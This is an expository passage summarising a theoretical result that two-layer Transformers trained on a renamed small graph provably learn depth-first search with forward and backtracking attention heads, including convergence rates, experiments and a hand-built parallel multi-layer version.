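*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) extended this kind of result to directed graphs with cycles and dead ends. The network learns depth-first search, writing down one node at a time. The search moves to a neighbour it hasn't visited, or goes back to the node it came from if there is none.

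A two-layer Transformer can do this with two heads in its second layer. The forward head raises the score of each node the current node points to and lowers the score of each node already visited. The backtracking head gives a smaller score to the node the search came from. The highest score therefore belongs to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, and otherwise to the previous node.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that training finds these scores, under strong restrictions. They trained only the matrices that determine the second layer's attention scores. They fixed the second layer's value matrices and the whole first layer, which copies information from the preceding symbol. All the training examples use the same small graph with its nodes renamed at random. The graph is a short chain that leads to a hub with several neighbours, and the correct text visits each neighbour in turn and returns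 to the hub.

The random renaming makes all nodes equivalent, so eight numbers describe the trainable matrices throughout training. The forward score grows like 2 log t with training time t, and the backtracking score like log t, so the network's output shifts towards unvisited neighbours. Although the network trains on a single graph shape, its worst error over all directed graphs with N nodes falls at least as fast as t^(−(N−1)/N), up to a constant.

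Their experiment with 16 nodes confirmed the growth rates. Early in training, the network chose a correct move in most of the 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The last errors took about 500 times as long to disappear, and they occurred in states where the current node also pointed back to the node the search had come from.

The starting weights must also have some off-diagonal entries slightly below the diagonal ones. If all entries start equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

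This theorem is about learning a step-by-step procedure, not a shortcut, because the trained network makes one move per prediction. Ma and Sojoudi also describe a parallel version, in which a Transformer with L ≥ 3 layers can check before each move whether the target is within 1 + 2^(L−3) steps. That is nine steps for six layers and 129 for ten. They construct the weights for this version by hand, and their training theorem covers only the two-layer network.
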